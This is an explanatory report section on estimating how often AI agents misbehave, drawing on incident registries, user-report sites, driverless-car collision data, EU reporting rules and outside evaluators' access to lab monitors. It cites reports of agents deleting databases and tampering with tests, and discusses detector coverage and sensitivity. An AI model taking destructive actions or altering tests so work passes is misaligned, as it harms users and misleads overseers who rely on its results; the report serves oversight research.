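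Even the proportions within a database depend on who reports. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records of incidents and demonstrated weaknesses involving AI agents. Among the 336 in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved actual harm. One website supplied 75 of those records. Without the ten largest sources, the share with actual harm rises to 40%. Kumar and colleagues say their registry can't be used to estimate failure rates.

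Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, because the same incident often appeared in several places. The two-list method relies on this kind of overlap, but Kumar and colleagues point out that the number of events that were never disclosed can't be estimated from it. As with OpenAI's employee reports, the sources may all contain the same conspicuous cases.

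User reports have the same limits. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from GitHub, Hacker News and the forum LessWrong. Its page, *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, describes them as "Reports, not verified events". A language model labeled 622 of them as destructive actions and 45 as test tampering, and rated 121 of the 3,607 as severe.

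Destructive actions may not be 14 times as common as test tampering, even though users report them 14 times as often, because people soon notice a missing database but may never notice a missing test. If users reported one destructive action in 100 and one case of test tampering in 10,000, there would have been 62,200 destructive actions and 450,000 cases of tampering, making tampering about seven times as common.

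Knowing the total number of sessions would help only a little. If every report were correct and the reports came from a billion sessions, the rate of reported misbehavior would be 3.6 per million. That would be a valid lower limit on the true rate, but probably far too low to guide a decision. The reports are more useful for finding behaviors that existing detectors don't look for and for testing those detectors on real cases, though users report only the cases they can see.

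### A test with driverless cars

Driverless cars are a rare case where an incident database can be compared with more complete records. Companies that test them in California must report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 85 months of these reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news coverage. The database had at most 4 incidents in a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions.

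The researchers used each source separately to assign every month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

This is close to no agreement, but the method made disagreement unavoidable in 46 of the 85 months. The database had no incidents in those months, and the researchers put them all in a phase that never occurred in the mandatory reports. The sources agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, compared with about 8 expected by chance. The database also includes a few incidents outside California.

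A simpler comparison leads to much the same conclusion, though. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, and allowing for delays of up to six months didn't make the correlation statistically significant. News-based counts were a poor guide to when collisions were rising or falling, even though the technology gets heavy news coverage. They are unlikely to do better for behavior that gets less coverage, such as an agent quietly deleting a test.

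The mileage reports supply the denominator needed to turn incident counts into rates. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. That fall could have been due to chance (p = 0.27).

Similar reporting rules for AI models are beginning to appear. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. This should make reports less dependent on publicity. Regulators would also need the number of sessions to calculate incident rates, and a company can report only the incidents it detects.

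### What outside evaluators could measure

Some evaluators now have much better access than the public. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a team of six METR researchers, who have company laptops and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

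Rein, from METR, and Kaufman, from the safety group Redwood Research, had similar access at OpenAI for three weeks in the summer. They could read the company's code, internal documents and instructions to its monitors, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. With this access, people outside the company could estimate coverage, which they could not do from public data.

Other quantities require access to the sessions themselves, or at least to the detectors' results.

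| Quantity | What evaluators would need |
|---|---|
| Coverage | A list of systems that run the models, and which of them send sessions to the detector |
| Flagged rate | The number of sessions the detector read and the number it flagged |
| Share of flags that are real | A random sample of flagged sessions |
| Sensitivity | Planted cases, a sample of unflagged sessions, or separate results from detectors that use different evidence |
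| Rate in unlogged traffic | Temporary recording of a random part of it |

Six people can't read enough random sessions to find many cases of a rare behavior, but they could read 300 flagged ones. In the million-session example, with 1,599 flags, they would confirm about 112 of the 300, which implies roughly 600 real cases among all the flags. If tests with planted cases showed that the detector catches 60% of cases, the estimate would rise to about 1,000, or 0.1% of the sessions it scanned. The share of all traffic that the detector scanned would then set upper and lower limits on the rate across all traffic.

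A company could publish the same numbers itself, and outsiders could repeat the arithmetic without access to the logs. With employee-like access, evaluators could choose the random sample themselves, check that the rule for confirming cases stayed the same, and find out whether the planted cases resembled real ones. But access to internal tools may not include permission to read customers' conversations. If evaluators could read only employees' sessions, they could estimate the rate only for those sessions.

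Access also doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

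Reporting a misbehavior rate might require fewer redactions, because readers can judge the estimate without knowing the total number of sessions, which may be commercially sensitive. Readers need the number of sessions in each sample, how the evaluators chose them, how many cases people confirmed, and what share of the traffic the evaluators could not sample.
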